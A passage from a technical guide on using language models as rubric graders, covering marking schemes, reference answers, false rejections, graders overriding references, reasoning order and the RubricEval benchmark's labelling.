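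Some of the people who wrote the notes also labelled the answers, so the agreement may partly reflect opinions they brought to both tasks. The engineers also didn't test notes against full reference answers, so the case for preferring notes rests on cost and flexibility, not on evidence of greater accuracy. Databricks' developer documentation now lists a similar built-in judge, which checks responses against written criteria for each example.

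### Marking schemes

When a criterion allows partial credit, the grader also needs to know how much credit an incomplete answer deserves, which a marking scheme sets out. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, tested marking schemes on a dataset of 435 model-written proofs of 145 competition mathematics problems, which experts scored from 0 to 7. A model drafted the schemes from reference solutions, and experts judged about 85% of the schemes reasonable and of high quality.

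Each grading scheme lists steps that earn points, common mistakes that lose points, and things that earn nothing. For one problem about polynomials, reducing it to a simpler case earns 1 point and each of the three later steps earns 2. A proof with a flawed lemma can score at most 5, and merely stating a theorem earns nothing.

Six models graded the proofs with the reference solution, the marking scheme, both or neither. The table shows how many points, on average, their scores differed from the experts'.

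| Grader | Neither | Reference | Scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The scheme alone reduced the error by 36 to 54%, and the reference alone by only 4 to 21%. This makes sense, because a complete proof shows the grader what earns 7 points but is little help in choosing between 2 and 4. Adding the reference to the scheme helped only o3. The other five graders did slightly worse, though the margins of error overlap. All six gave higher scores with the reference added, which offset o3's strictness but left the others scoring too generously.

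The scheme helps partly because the experts had used the same one. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 the reference with a newly generated scheme instead of the experts' scheme, its error rose from 0.96 to 1.16 or 1.20, depending on which model had written the new scheme. The error with the reference alone was 1.33, so the new schemes provided between a third and a half of the original scheme's added benefit. A team that wants its grader to match its experts should give both the same scheme.

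Graders can also reward a response for resembling the scheme. The researchers' best grader, which combined five runs of o3, sometimes gave high scores to proofs that had all the expected sections and lemmas but a false central claim. Experts who reviewed the draft schemes also found that many gave points for stating a lemma without proving it. A list of what earns no credit guards against both problems and is worth including even for criteria with only two verdicts. The graders in this experiment gave each proof a single total score, so we don't know how well they judged each step.

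### Examples and longer wording

A smaller change is to add examples in brackets to the criterion. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a benchmark with 101 research questions and 2,593 human-written criteria. Nine annotators supplied the expert verdicts on reports from three commercial research agents. Adding a few short examples to the criteria, such as the name of a relevant study or policy, raised the grader's macro-F1 on met-or-unmet verdicts from 0.70 to 0.72, 0.73 to 0.76 and 0.71 to 0.72 for the three agents.

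Sharma and colleagues also had a language model rewrite each criterion with extra qualifiers and examples. Macro-F1 fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56, close to the 0.5 or so that tossing a coin would give. Such a large fall suggests that many of the rewritten criteria no longer meant the same thing, which is also the researchers' explanation. The expert verdicts were probably for the original wording, so the grader may have applied the new criteria correctly and still scored badly. Anyone using a rewritten criterion with old labels should first check that it still accepts and rejects the same responses.

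Examples suit C better than A. For C, the author could add "e.g. 'the payments might not arrive', but not 'counterparty default exposure'" to show the grader what plain language means here. For A, a list of example values would only leave the grader unsure which other values count.

### Level descriptions and finer criteria

Level descriptions explain what each score means, but general ones may not help the grader much. In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, Baek, Hur and Kim (2026) had four open-source models recommend drug treatments for 16 synthetic patients with type 2 diabetes. The same four models then graded the recommendations on seven questions, in two ways. In one, the grader gave a score from 0 to 100 with only general descriptions of the score bands. In the other, it had a rubric for that patient and gave each element 0, 1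 or 2 points, which a formula converted to the same 100-point scale.

With general descriptions, the average score was between 74 and 78 on every question. With the patient rubrics, the averages ranged from 27 to 66. The drop was smallest, about 8 points, on whether the treatment suited the patient's other illnesses, and largest, about 50 points, on cost-effectiveness, which depended on Korean insurance rules. This is consistent with other studies, in which graders without a reference were lenient.

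Half the recommendations came from models that could consult reference documents, which should have improved the recommendations. These scored 10 to 17 points higher than the rest when graded without the patient rubrics and 20 to 72 points higher when graded with them. But no clinician scored the recommendations, so we don't know how large the gap should have been. The documents may also have covered the same guidance as the rubrics, which would widen the gap. And because the scoring format changed along with the rubric, Baek and colleagues can't say how much of the effect came from the rubric's content.

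*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) tested level descriptions more fairly. Its dataset, LEGIT, splits Korean court judgments into the issues in dispute and the court's conclusion on each. The grader decides whether a response raises each issue and reaches the right conclusion on it. For comparison, the same graders also gave each response a single score from 0 to 10, using the full judgment as a reference and descriptions of what 0, 3, 7 and 10 meant. Different models agreed with each other more when they graded issue by issue, even though the reference for the single score contained the same information.

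This comparison only measures agreement between models, so it doesn't show that the finer criteria were more accurate. Five of the ten LEGIT points also depend on whether the response predicts the court's final order, which graders should find easy to agree on. In a separate test on 44 responses, the GPT and Gemini graders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.62 to 0.74 with lawyers, compared with 0.87 between two groups of lawyers. (Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.) Gemini 2.0 Flash, the grader that Lee and colleagues examined most closely, was too lenient and often accepted a legal concept that resembled the right one. Breaking a judgment into issues evidently doesn't prevent this, but a grading note that describes the likely confusion might.

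In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) gave their grader both a reference solution and a ten-dimension rubric for German law exams. On 45 solutions, the grader's scores correlated at 0.76 with the average scores of three blind human reviewers. Agreement was lowest on formal correctness and terminology. The researchers didn't test the reference and the rubric separately, so we can't tell whether both were necessary.

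When Sharma and colleagues added an intermediate verdict, "partially satisfied", to the usual two, macro-F1 fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.53–0.57. Some of the drop is expected, because guessing among three verdicts scores only about 0.33, but graders and experts also seem to apply "partially satisfied" differently. It is probably safer to split the criterion in two, for example into "names the main risk" and "explains it without unexplained jargon".

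### Telling the grader how to use a reference

If the author does supply a full reference, the prompt should explain what it is for. The best evidence comes from pairwise preference judging. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 open models references written by GPT-4o and measured how often the models picked the response people preferred. Accuracy was 74.0% and 74.8% with two existing prompts with little guidance on using the reference, about 2 points higher than with similar prompts without a reference. With explicit instructions, it was 79.1%, compared with 73.7% for the researchers' own prompt without a reference.

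The explicit instructions present the reference as an example of a successful response. The model should check facts against it, especially numbers, consider how closely each response matches it, and penalize content that goes beyond it. A simpler prompt, which had the model pick whichever response was more similar to the reference, scored 77.7%. With GPT-4o as the judge, this prompt scored 84.6%, compared with 86.8% without a reference. Adding a list of general grading rules to the explicit instructions lowered the 11 models' average to 75.2%.

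Shi and colleagues also had the models score responses one at a time, from 1 to 5, and references helped there too. But they compared the two scores to see which response won, so this is still pairwise evidence.

Some of these instructions would be harmful in criterion-by-criterion grading. A response that gives $243 and adds a sensitivity analysis still meets criterion A, whether or not the reference contains one. The prompt that Ma and colleagues used for single proofs is a better example to follow. Under that prompt, the reference may not be the only valid solution, but a unique final answer has to match it, and a proof that uses another method earns the points for equivalent steps.

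The strongest grader, o3, was more accurate with this flexible prompt than with a strict one that penalized any departure from the marking scheme. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini were more accurate with the strict prompt, which reduced their tendency to score too high. But all three were worse at ranking proofs of the same problem with the strict prompt, so it seems better to start with the flexible one and check for leniency.

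For a single criterion, the instruction could be: "Use the reference only to check what this criterion requires. Accept other methods, wording and order. Do not require anything that is in the reference but not in the criterion." This wording is based on the results above but has not been tested.

### A grading note for criterion A

The short note suggested earlier for A would accept "any rounding" of $243.43, which is too loose, since $200 is a rounding of $243.43. The accepted range should cover the figures a correct method produces when people round intermediate steps. Discount factors rounded to two decimals give $245, and yearly values rounded to the nearest dollar give $244. Factors rounded to one decimal give $250, which is probably too rough for a finance task.

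It also helps to list the wrong figures that the grader is most likely to see. Forgetting to subtract the cost gives $1,243, and ignoring discounting gives $500. A common spreadsheet mistake, which discounts every cash flow, including today's cost, by one year too many, gives $221. The full note might read:

> The expected answer is $243.43. Accept any final figure from $243 to $245. The $1,000 is paid today and is not discounted. Each $500 arrives at the end of the year, and the 10% rate compounds annually. Accept any method, including a formula, a table or a spreadsheet, whether or not the response shows its working. Give no credit for $1,243 (cost not subtracted), $500 (no discounting), $368 (receipts at the start of each year), $221 (every cash flow discounted by an extra year), or a formula with no final figure. If the response gives several figures, grade the one it presents as its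 final answer. Ignore the discussion of risk.

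## When a reference answer misleads the grader

The grading note for criterion A can require $243 because the task states when the money arrives. If the task said only that the project returns $500 a year for three years, many analysts would assume that the money comes in evenly and would discount each $500 from the middle of its year. Each receipt would then be worth about 4.9% more (a factor of √1.1), so the receipts would come to about $1,304 and the net present value to about $304. That answer is valid, but a grader that matches figures to a reference of $243 would reject it.

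A reference can also be wrong. If its author discounts every cash flow by an extra year, the reference gives $221 and the grader rejects $243. Sometimes the reference is right but the grader overrides it. Suppose the task requires mid-year discounting and the reference gives $304. A grader that learned the end-of-year method from many textbooks may still treat $243 as the correct answer. A good response fails in all three cases, so the score alone doesn't show which problem to fix.

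### One good answer among many

A news article can have many good summaries, so summarization is a useful test of what happens when the reference is only one of several good answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* used FRANK, a dataset in which people labelled each sentence of model-written summaries as factually correct or not. FRANK also has a human-written summary of every article, which served as the reference. The grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, looked for errors in 310 summaries containing 632 labelled sentences. It saw each summary alone, with the reference, with the source article, or with both. Flagging a correct sentence is equivalent to marking a met criterion as unmet.

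| Shown beside the summary | Wrong sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.544 | 0.565 |
| Reference | 95% | 85% | 0.535 | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| Article and reference | 93% | 70% | 0.579 | 0.618 |

Precision is the share of flagged sentences that contain an error. The grader was no more precise with the reference alone than with neither the reference nor the article, and both results are close to chance. Giving it the article raised precision by 0.195, from 0.544 to 0.739. Adding the reference to the article lowered precision by 0.160, or 82% of that gain.

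The grader still found the errors, but it also flagged far more correct sentences. Suppose an article reports the cause of a factory fire and the number of people injured, and the reference mentions only the cause. If a summary gives the correct number of injured, the grader flags that sentence because the reference doesn't support it, even though the article does.

The researchers suggest that the grader keeps doing this even when it has the article because comparing two short summaries is easier than finding the relevant passage in an article. They didn't test this directly, but the error rates are consistent with it. With both texts, the grader flagged 70% of correct sentences, much closer to the 85% it flagged with the reference alone than to the 31% with the article alone.

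The result held in two repeat runs, but it was tested with only one grader and one set of summaries. The grader's complaints were free text, so a small language model matched each one to a sentence, and no person checked the matches. A sentence counted as flagged if the grader complained about it in any of three runs, which increases false alarms in every row of the table.

The researchers' record of predictions also calls for some caution, more about their theory than about their measurements. They wrote down 83 predictions before running the experiments and tested 81. Only 32 met the threshold they had set, and most of the numerical predictions from their theory failed. The two predictions about reference answers on FRANK succeeded, but the researchers had already seen some of the FRANK results when they wrote them. Outsiders also can't check the record, because the researchers kept it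 in a private repository.

Adding the reference to the source material raised the same grader's balanced accuracy by about 5 points on questions with one right answer, but lowered it by 15 points on the summaries. On the questions with one right answer, the grader caught 88% of wrong answers with the reference and 85% with the source material. The researchers ran this comparison as an exploratory follow-up, without making a prediction beforehand.

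### Finding the rejected alternatives

The most direct check is to see which expert-approved responses the grader rejects. Suppose experts approve 100 responses to the looser version of the task, 80 with end-of-year discounting and 20 with mid-year. If the grader rejects 2 of the 80 and 19 of the 20, sorting the rejections by method shows that the reference is the cause. The overall false rejection rate of 21%, taken alone, looks like general strictness.

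A grader that rarely accepts wrong responses can still reject many correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of automatic verifiers, describes a mathematics reward model that accepted 2.0% of the wrong responses in one test but rejected 39.2% of the correct ones.

Another check is to grade the same responses again with a different valid reference. Replacing the $243 solution with the $304 solution should change few verdicts if the grader uses the reference only as a guide, but will flip nearly all 100 if it matches figures. For criterion C, the second reference could explain the same risk in different words. An expert has to accept the second reference but doesn't have to grade the responses.

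When a grader rejects an answer labelled correct, the rejection is sometimes right. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) examined proofs that the dataset labelled correct but graders had rejected. Many of the strongest models' rejections pointed to critical errors that the human labellers had missed, while many of the smaller models' rejections were baseless. It is therefore worth reading the grader's objection before deciding whether the grader or the label is wrong.

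### Source material instead of a reference

A response can make any claim that the source material supports, including claims missing from the reference answer, which is only one example of a good response. To apply a criterion such as "every figure in the memo agrees with the company's accounts", the grader therefore needs the accounts. A reference memo would leave out many correct figures, and a grader relying on it might flag them.

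Giving a grader the source material can improve its accuracy much more than switching to a better grader. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* tested three graders on 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of fact-checking datasets. Their balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the source document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The most expensive grader cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but without the document it was far less accurate than the cheapest grader with it.

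The source has to be the right one, though. On answers to questions about retrieved passages, replacing the true passages with passages from another question raised false alarms from 7.5 to 20.9 per error-free answer, well above the 12.4 with no passages. Mixing the true passages in with ten irrelevant documents did less harm, lowering recall (the share of errors found) by 5 points.

The grader may need only a small part of the source. In a test on 166 answers, showing it only the three source sentences nearest each claim, 11% of the material, preserved 98% of the recall but slightly increased false alarms. Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for every complaint is a simple remedy for a grader that rejects too much. It cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer and barely affected recall.

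Source material doesn't always help. The gains were small for dialogue and for summaries of long documents, and on translations from English into two other languages, the grader's error detection fell by 7 to 11 points when it saw the source. Source material also isn't enough when the grader can't do the arithmetic. To confirm both $243 and $304, a grader that can't calculate them from the cash flows and discount rate needs the results, with the assumption behind each.

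False rejections do more damage when a system acts on them. In another experiment, models revised their responses after a grader criticized them, and a program checked whether the revisions met the original instructions. The grader saw neither the instructions nor a reference, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of references. The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70% after the criticism, while simply telling the models to revise raised it to 87%. Acting on the criticism fixed 90 requirements and broke 331, including 185 that the grader had wrongly marked as failed.

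### A reference that did not cause false rejections

Software bugs also have many valid fixes, but in *SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) the official fix did not mislead the grader in the same way. The grader, built on Claude Opus 4.5, judged code changes with and without the official fix. Having the fix cut false acceptances from 14.3% to 8.7%, and false rejections hardly changed (0.2% without it, 0.3% with it).

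In one case, the official fix even helped an alternative solution get full credit. A model had added a text filter to Django, a web framework, but left some unresolved editing marks in a test file. Without the official fix, the grader gave the change 1 point out of 4 because of those marks. With the fix, it recognized that the new filter behaved the same way as the official one and gave all 4 points.

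These rates can miss false rejections of unusual but valid changes, the responses most at risk. A test script decided which changes counted as correct, and Guan and colleagues show that such scripts sometimes reject valid alternatives. If the script rejected a valid change, a grader that also rejected it was marked right.

Even so, the contrast with the summaries probably isn't just an artefact. The code grader could run the program, and it used the official fix to work out the required behaviour before reviewing the change. It could therefore check more than resemblance to the reference, whereas a grader with only a reference summary could not.

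### Allowing for more than one answer

The simplest remedy is to remove the choice. If the task states that the money arrives at the end of each year, $304 is no longer valid. If the choice should remain, a grading note can list both figures with their assumptions. The template in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), a study of question answering over several turns, lists other acceptable answers for the grader and states that each counts in full. A grader prompt reproduced in *QED-Nano* (2026), a paper on training a small model to write proofs, uses the reference solution "as an anchor for sufficiency, not exclusivity", meaning that a solution can pass by matching the reference but doesn't have to match it.

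When valid approaches differ too much to cover in a short note, the grader can choose from several full references. For competition proofs, *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) collected many solutions to each problem from an online forum. Gemini 2.5 Pro then grouped similar solutions, found the group closest to the proof being graded, and graded the proof against that group. Compared with grading without any reference, this reduced the average difference from human scores, on a scale from 0 to 7, from 1.76 to 1.58 points on one dataset and from 2.32 to 2.27 on another.

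These modest gains became much larger when the model first turned the matching solution into a marking scheme, which reduced the difference to between 1.19 and 1.50 points. Mahdavi and colleagues compared their method with no reference rather than with one fixed reference, so the experiment doesn't show how much choosing the closest solution contributed.

### When the reference is wrong

Wrong references are common enough to look for, as the review of MT-Bench's model-written answers showed. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents revive old software, found 28 defects in its own automatic checks, 24 of which rejected correct work. In one case, three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that contradicted the reference, which included a scale factor that the instructions did not define.

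Such agreement between models is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove the reference wrong. In another case, four models agreed on an area that differed from the reference, and the reference was right. The program that produced the reference had repaired a shape whose sides crossed and then measured its area. The grading program measured the area without making that repair, so the two programs used "area" for different quantities.

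A wrong reference, unlike one that is merely too narrow, tends to make the grader reject nearly all the good responses to a task, whatever method they use. With a reference of $221, for example, the grader would reject both the $243 and the $304 responses. One should therefore count false rejections separately for each task. Where no expert verdicts exist, one can list the tasks on which several models give the same answer and it differs from the reference, and have an expert settle those.

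Rechecking rejected answers also helps. *TinyV* (2025) used two language models to recheck mathematics answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Most of the wrongly rejected answers differed from the reference only in language, format or notation, but the recheck also found three questions whose reference answers were wrong.

Grading the reference answer against itself won't reveal an error, because it will always match. The expert should solve the task without seeing the reference and then compare the two answers. Correcting the reference means regrading every response to that task, including those that passed, because some may have passed by making the same mistake.

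References that the grader writes itself can also mislead it. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that they made grading worse on questions the grader had answered wrongly.

### When the grader overrides the reference

A correct reference doesn't help if the grader ignores it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens by giving graders references that contradicted what the graders had learned in training. They replaced the reference answers to 3,452 questions with wrong ones. The questions came from four datasets covering general knowledge, science and facts that change over time. In a random swap, the wrong answer came from another question but was of the same type, such as a person or a number. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer.

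Graders had instructions to judge answers by the reference. Each question had one answer that matched the original reference and one that matched the swapped reference. A grader given the swapped reference should therefore accept the false answer and reject the true one. Guessing scores 50%. People reviewed the swaps and the answers to confirm that each pair had the right label.

The test covered thirteen graders. The table shows how many points of accuracy seven of them lost when the references changed, as a range across the four datasets.

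| Grader | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.1 to 48.7 | 8.4 to 22.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.0 to 41.1 | 4.4 to 16.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.5 to 59.8 | 0.2 to 13.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.3 to 57.6 | 0.3 to 15.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 13.0 to 49.3 | 1.4 to 19.1 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 1.9 to 13.8 | −0.1 to 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 0.4 to 2.8 | 0.0 to 1.3 |

The losses were largest on science questions, where Llama 3.3 70B scored 36.2% after random swaps, well below chance. Graders failed in different ways. GPT-4o mostly rejected answers that matched the new reference, rejecting 86% of them on the science questions. On the same questions, Qwen 2.5 72B more often accepted the true answer even though the reference contradicted it.

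The graders could evidently do the task, because the loss almost disappeared when the new reference matched the grader's own wrong answer. The loss was larger when the new reference was a famous person, and smallest on facts that change quickly. Larger models weren't consistently better. These results suggest that graders override a reference when they have a strong competing answer of their own.

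*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* found something similar without a reference. On questions with one right answer, a grader flagged 54% of correct responses when it saw the question and the response, but only 20% when it saw the response alone. The researchers had predicted that removing the question would make grading worse. They suspect that the question led the grader to recall its own answer and compare the response with it, although the prompts also differed in wording.

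Random swaps exaggerate the practical problem. One of them made Bing Russell, an actor, Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and few real references are that absurd. Plausible swaps are closer to an outdated fact or an unusual convention, and they hurt most graders' performance far less. Graders also followed the reference more often on fast-changing facts, which is reassuring because those are the facts on which a correct reference is most likely to contradict what a model learned.

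Overriding the reference can even be reasonable. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports a manual check of 30 of its grader's verdicts, which found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the reference concerned the actress who played the girl in the 2003 film. The grader ignored the reference and accepted a response explaining that the two children in the story have no names.

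### Whether prompts or reasoning fix it

Lee and colleagues tried four prompting remedies with GPT-4o. One told the grader to rely only on the reference, not outside knowledge. This reduced the loss caused by random swaps to between 18.5 and 34.1 points, but it reduced the loss caused by plausible swaps by only 0.5 to 1.8 points. Showing the grader worked examples with swapped references had mixed effects.

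Asking the grader to reason before giving its verdict reduced the loss from plausible swaps to between 2.1 and 17.8 points. With random swaps, it increased the loss on three of the four datasets, including from 48.7 to 66.2 points on the science questions. In the Mowgli case, the grader wrote that the reference was incorrect, named Shere Khan as the right answer and rejected the response that matched the reference. The researchers read 50 cases in which adding reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and found that the grader had overridden the reference in the same way in all of them. Taking a majority vote over several reasoned verdicts didn't fix this.

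Reasoning models did much better, as the last two rows of the table show. Comparing the two versions of Qwen3 30B is more useful than comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4o, which differ in many ways besides reasoning.

But a grader that always follows the reference also repeats its mistakes. When the reference was wrong, GPT-5 rejected the true answer 92 to 99% of the time. In this experiment that was the right verdict, because the instructions defined correctness by the reference. In a real benchmark with a mistaken reference of $221, the same behaviour would fail almost every response that gave the correct answer of $243. Switching to a grader that follows references more closely therefore makes it more important to check them first.

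To test whether a grader overrides its reference, one can give it deliberately wrong references on a small sample. If the correct answer is $243 and the reference is $221, the grader should reject a response of $243 and accept one of $221. Both responses are necessary because a grader that rejects everything would get the first one right. The wrong references should be plausible, and these verdicts must stay out of the benchmark's scores.

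If the grader fails, the evidence favours switching to a reasoning model over rewriting the prompt. Explaining a surprising reference may also help, for example with "The company's rules require mid-year discounting, so the answer is $304 and not $243." This gives the grader a reason to set aside its usual method, though the swap experiments didn't test such explanations.

A grader could also be prompted to give a verdict based on the reference and to note, in a separate field, whether the reference looks wrong. An expert could then review the flagged references, and the grader's suspicions wouldn't change any scores on their own.

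## Having the grader reason before it gives a verdict

Written reasoning sometimes leads a grader to override a surprising reference, but when there is no reference, it may be the only way to get the verdict right. On criterion A, a grader that reasons in writing can discount the three payments to 454.55, 413.22 and 375.66, add them up to get 1,243.43, subtract the cost and see that $343 is wrong. A grader that has to answer "met" or "unmet" immediately must do all of these steps internally before it writes its first word.

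Other checks are also easier when the grader writes them out. One criterion in a medical training set requires an answer about vitamin B1 deficiency to list at least four distinct symptoms for each of two forms of beriberi, as separate bullet points. The grader has to find both lists, count the entries, ignore duplicates and check the layout. Copying out the symptoms makes them easier to count. Criterion B needs much less written checking.

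Reasoning can't supply a fact that the grader doesn't know. When the graders in *No Free Labels* had no reference, they did badly on questions they couldn't answer, even though they could all reason first.

### Why the verdict has to come last

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends only on the prompt and the tokens already written. A grader's written reasoning can therefore change its verdict only if the reasoning comes first. Let x be the prompt, r the written reasoning and v the verdict. A grader that gives its verdict first draws v from p(v | x). A grader that reasons first draws r from p(r | x) and then v from p(v | x, r).

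Some published prompts ask for the verdict before the reason. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, June 2026) includes the template that its graders used on medical and science rubrics, including the rubric with the beriberi criterion. For each criterion, the grader writes an identifier, then "satisfied" with true or false, then a one-sentence "reason". The reason may help a person check the verdict later, but it comes too late to affect that verdict. It could still influence the verdicts on later criteria, because the template covers the whole rubric in one call.

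How much this order hurts the grading depends on the model. The default grader during training, GPT-4o mini, does no thinking of its own before it answers. The final evaluation used GPT-5.4, a reasoning model that may have thought about each criterion before writing anything, depending on its settings. Rezaei and colleagues didn't try the opposite order, so their results don't show how many verdicts it would have changed.

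A grader's scores can change a lot depending on whether it writes its reasons before or after the score. In *LLM as a Scorer* (2024), GPT-4 rated 25 sets of dialogues ten times each. Its average score was 5.34 when it wrote its reasons first and 3.26 when it wrote the score first. The researchers didn't compare the scores with human ratings, so the experiment doesn't show which order gave more accurate scores.

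An older paper, *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Chiang and Lee, 2023), did make that comparison, and its result does not fit well with the simple account above. In the experiment, ChatGPT rated news summaries on four qualities. The table shows how well ChatGPT's ratings correlated with human ratings.

| Output | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
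|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Score, then explanation | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Analysis, then score | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Chiang and Lee found that asking a model to explain its score helped even when the explanation came after the score and so could not have affected it. They suggest that a model asked to explain its rating tends to choose one that is easy to explain, and that such ratings are closer to those people give. They found no significant difference between explaining before the score and explaining after it.

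The two orders might well differ more on criterion A, because the version of ChatGPT tested is several generations old and overall ratings of fluency need no arithmetic. But the experiment shows that a request for reasons can change ratings through its wording alone. To measure what the reasoning itself contributes, one should compare "reason, then verdict" with "verdict, then reason" as well as with a bare verdict.

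### The RubricEval experiment

The most direct evidence on single criteria comes from *RubricEval*, published in March 2026. It contains 3,486 judgments of whether a response met a criterion for following instructions, split into an easy set of 2,034 and a hard set of 1,452. The instructions and criteria came from six existing benchmarks, and people wrote or checked all the criteria. Nine open models wrote the responses, so the failures are ones that models actually make.

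Two graders judged a sample from both parts in four ways. They saw either one criterion or the whole list per call, and gave either a verdict alone or a rationale followed by a verdict. The table shows their balanced accuracy in percent.

| | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole list, verdicts only | 61.0 | 63.4 |
| Whole list, reasoning first | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| One criterion, verdict only | 69.0 | 75.5 |
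| One criterion, reasoning first | 77.4 | 82.2 |

Reasoning added 7 to 9 points, and grading one criterion at a time added 7 to 12. The two gains were nearly independent, since reasoning helped about as much when the grader judged the whole list of criteria at once as when it judged one at a time.

With one criterion per call, reasoning helped most on single-turn instructions that set many requirements at once, where Qwen gained 12 points and GPT-4.1 gained 13. Both gained about 9 points on multi-turn conversations. For requirements set by a system prompt, Qwen gained 6 points and GPT-4.1 gained 3. On instructions with logical structure, such as "if the text is in French, do this, otherwise do that", Qwen gained 8 points but GPT-4.1 gained only 2.

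There is no such comparison for different types of criterion. The published breakdown by type covers four other graders, all of which reasoned first. GPT-4o was right on 79% of criteria about style and tone, 69% of those about quantities and 61% of those about the order of items. The reasoning model o3-mini also scored 79% on style and tone, but 89% on each of the other two types. So asking a grader for an analysis doesn't guarantee that it will count correctly, even though an analysis ought to help with counting.

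Combining reasoning with single-criterion grading also brought different graders' scores closer together. GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.1 graded one model's responses on CFBench, one of the six source benchmarks. When they graded the whole list of criteria at once without reasoning, their scores ranged from 55% (GPT-5.1) to 80% (GPT-4o). When they graded one criterion at a time and reasoned first, the scores ranged from 62% to 74%. With the first set-up, the choice of grader could easily change a model's score by more than the gap between two models on a leaderboard. The narrower range is not in itself evidence that the scores were more accurate.

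### How far the labels favour reasoning

Models supplied nearly all the labels in *RubricEval*, and how they did so affects the result. Four graders (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2) first judged each response on its whole list of criteria. The researchers discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The graders then judged each remaining criterion again, separately and with a written rationale. If they now agreed, their verdict became the label and the criterion went into the easy part. If they still disagreed, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the rationales and decided. Criteria on which those two agreed went into the hard part, and the researchers dropped the rest.

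GPT-4.1 was therefore both a labelling model and one of the two graders. On the easy part, each label is the verdict GPT-4.1 gave when it judged that criterion alone with a rationale. Its 95.7% balanced accuracy there largely shows that it agrees with its own earlier verdicts. When it grades without reasoning, its accuracy falls to 86.5%. That drop shows how often these verdicts differ from its reasoned ones, not how often they are wrong.

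Qwen2.5-32B had no part in the labelling, so its results are better evidence. With one criterion per call, reasoning raised its balanced accuracy from 79.7% to 88.0% on the easy part and from 51.0% to 62.8% on the hard part. The second gain is encouraging because, without reasoning, its verdicts on the hard part were no better than guesses. But the labels could still favour reasoning, since a grader that reasons may make the same mistakes as the labelling models that wrote rationales or thought at length before deciding.

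The only check on the models' labels comes from two human annotators, who labelled a random sample of 160 criteria and matched the models on 85.0% of them, with a kappa of 0.70. If 15% of all labels are wrong, those errors seem unlikely to explain all of Qwen's 8.4-point gain. If reasoning made no difference where the label was right, it would have to produce a net shift towards the wrong label on more than half of the mislabelled criteria (8.4/15 = 56%). This calculation is rough because it treats balanced accuracy as raw accuracy. Wrong labels could still account for a few points of the gain, and could also hide part of it if they are wrong for reasons unrelated to how the grader works.

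o3 had a more obvious advantage. It had the highest balanced accuracy on the hard part, 84.8%, measured against labels that it had helped to decide. A hard criterion on which o3 and DeepSeek-R1 made the same mistake stayed in the set with the wrong label, and o3 could then score a point by repeating the mistake. Having decided the labels didn't guarantee a high score, however, since DeepSeek-R1 reached only 73.6%. Gemini 3 Pro, which had no such advantage, reached 83.0% and was slightly ahead of o3 on macro-F1.

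Some independent evidence also suggests that o3 is a good grader. Before building the full set, the researchers had people label 506 judgments, half of them on responses that GPT-4.1 had edited to reverse the correct verdict. On the cases that the four labelling graders disputed, o3 was the most accurate single model, at 79.9%. It is probably among the best of the graders tested, but we can't tell from the hard part whether it is better than Gemini 3 Pro.

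### One criterion per call or the whole list

The labelling also exaggerates how much accuracy graders lose by grading a whole list at once. *RubricEval* kept a criterion only if the four labelling graders had disagreed about it when they saw the whole list, which excluded most of the criteria that whole-list graders find easy. Whatever the final label, at least one of the four must have been wrong about each remaining criterion in that pass, so their average accuracy on those criteria can't exceed 75%, however well they grade whole lists in general.

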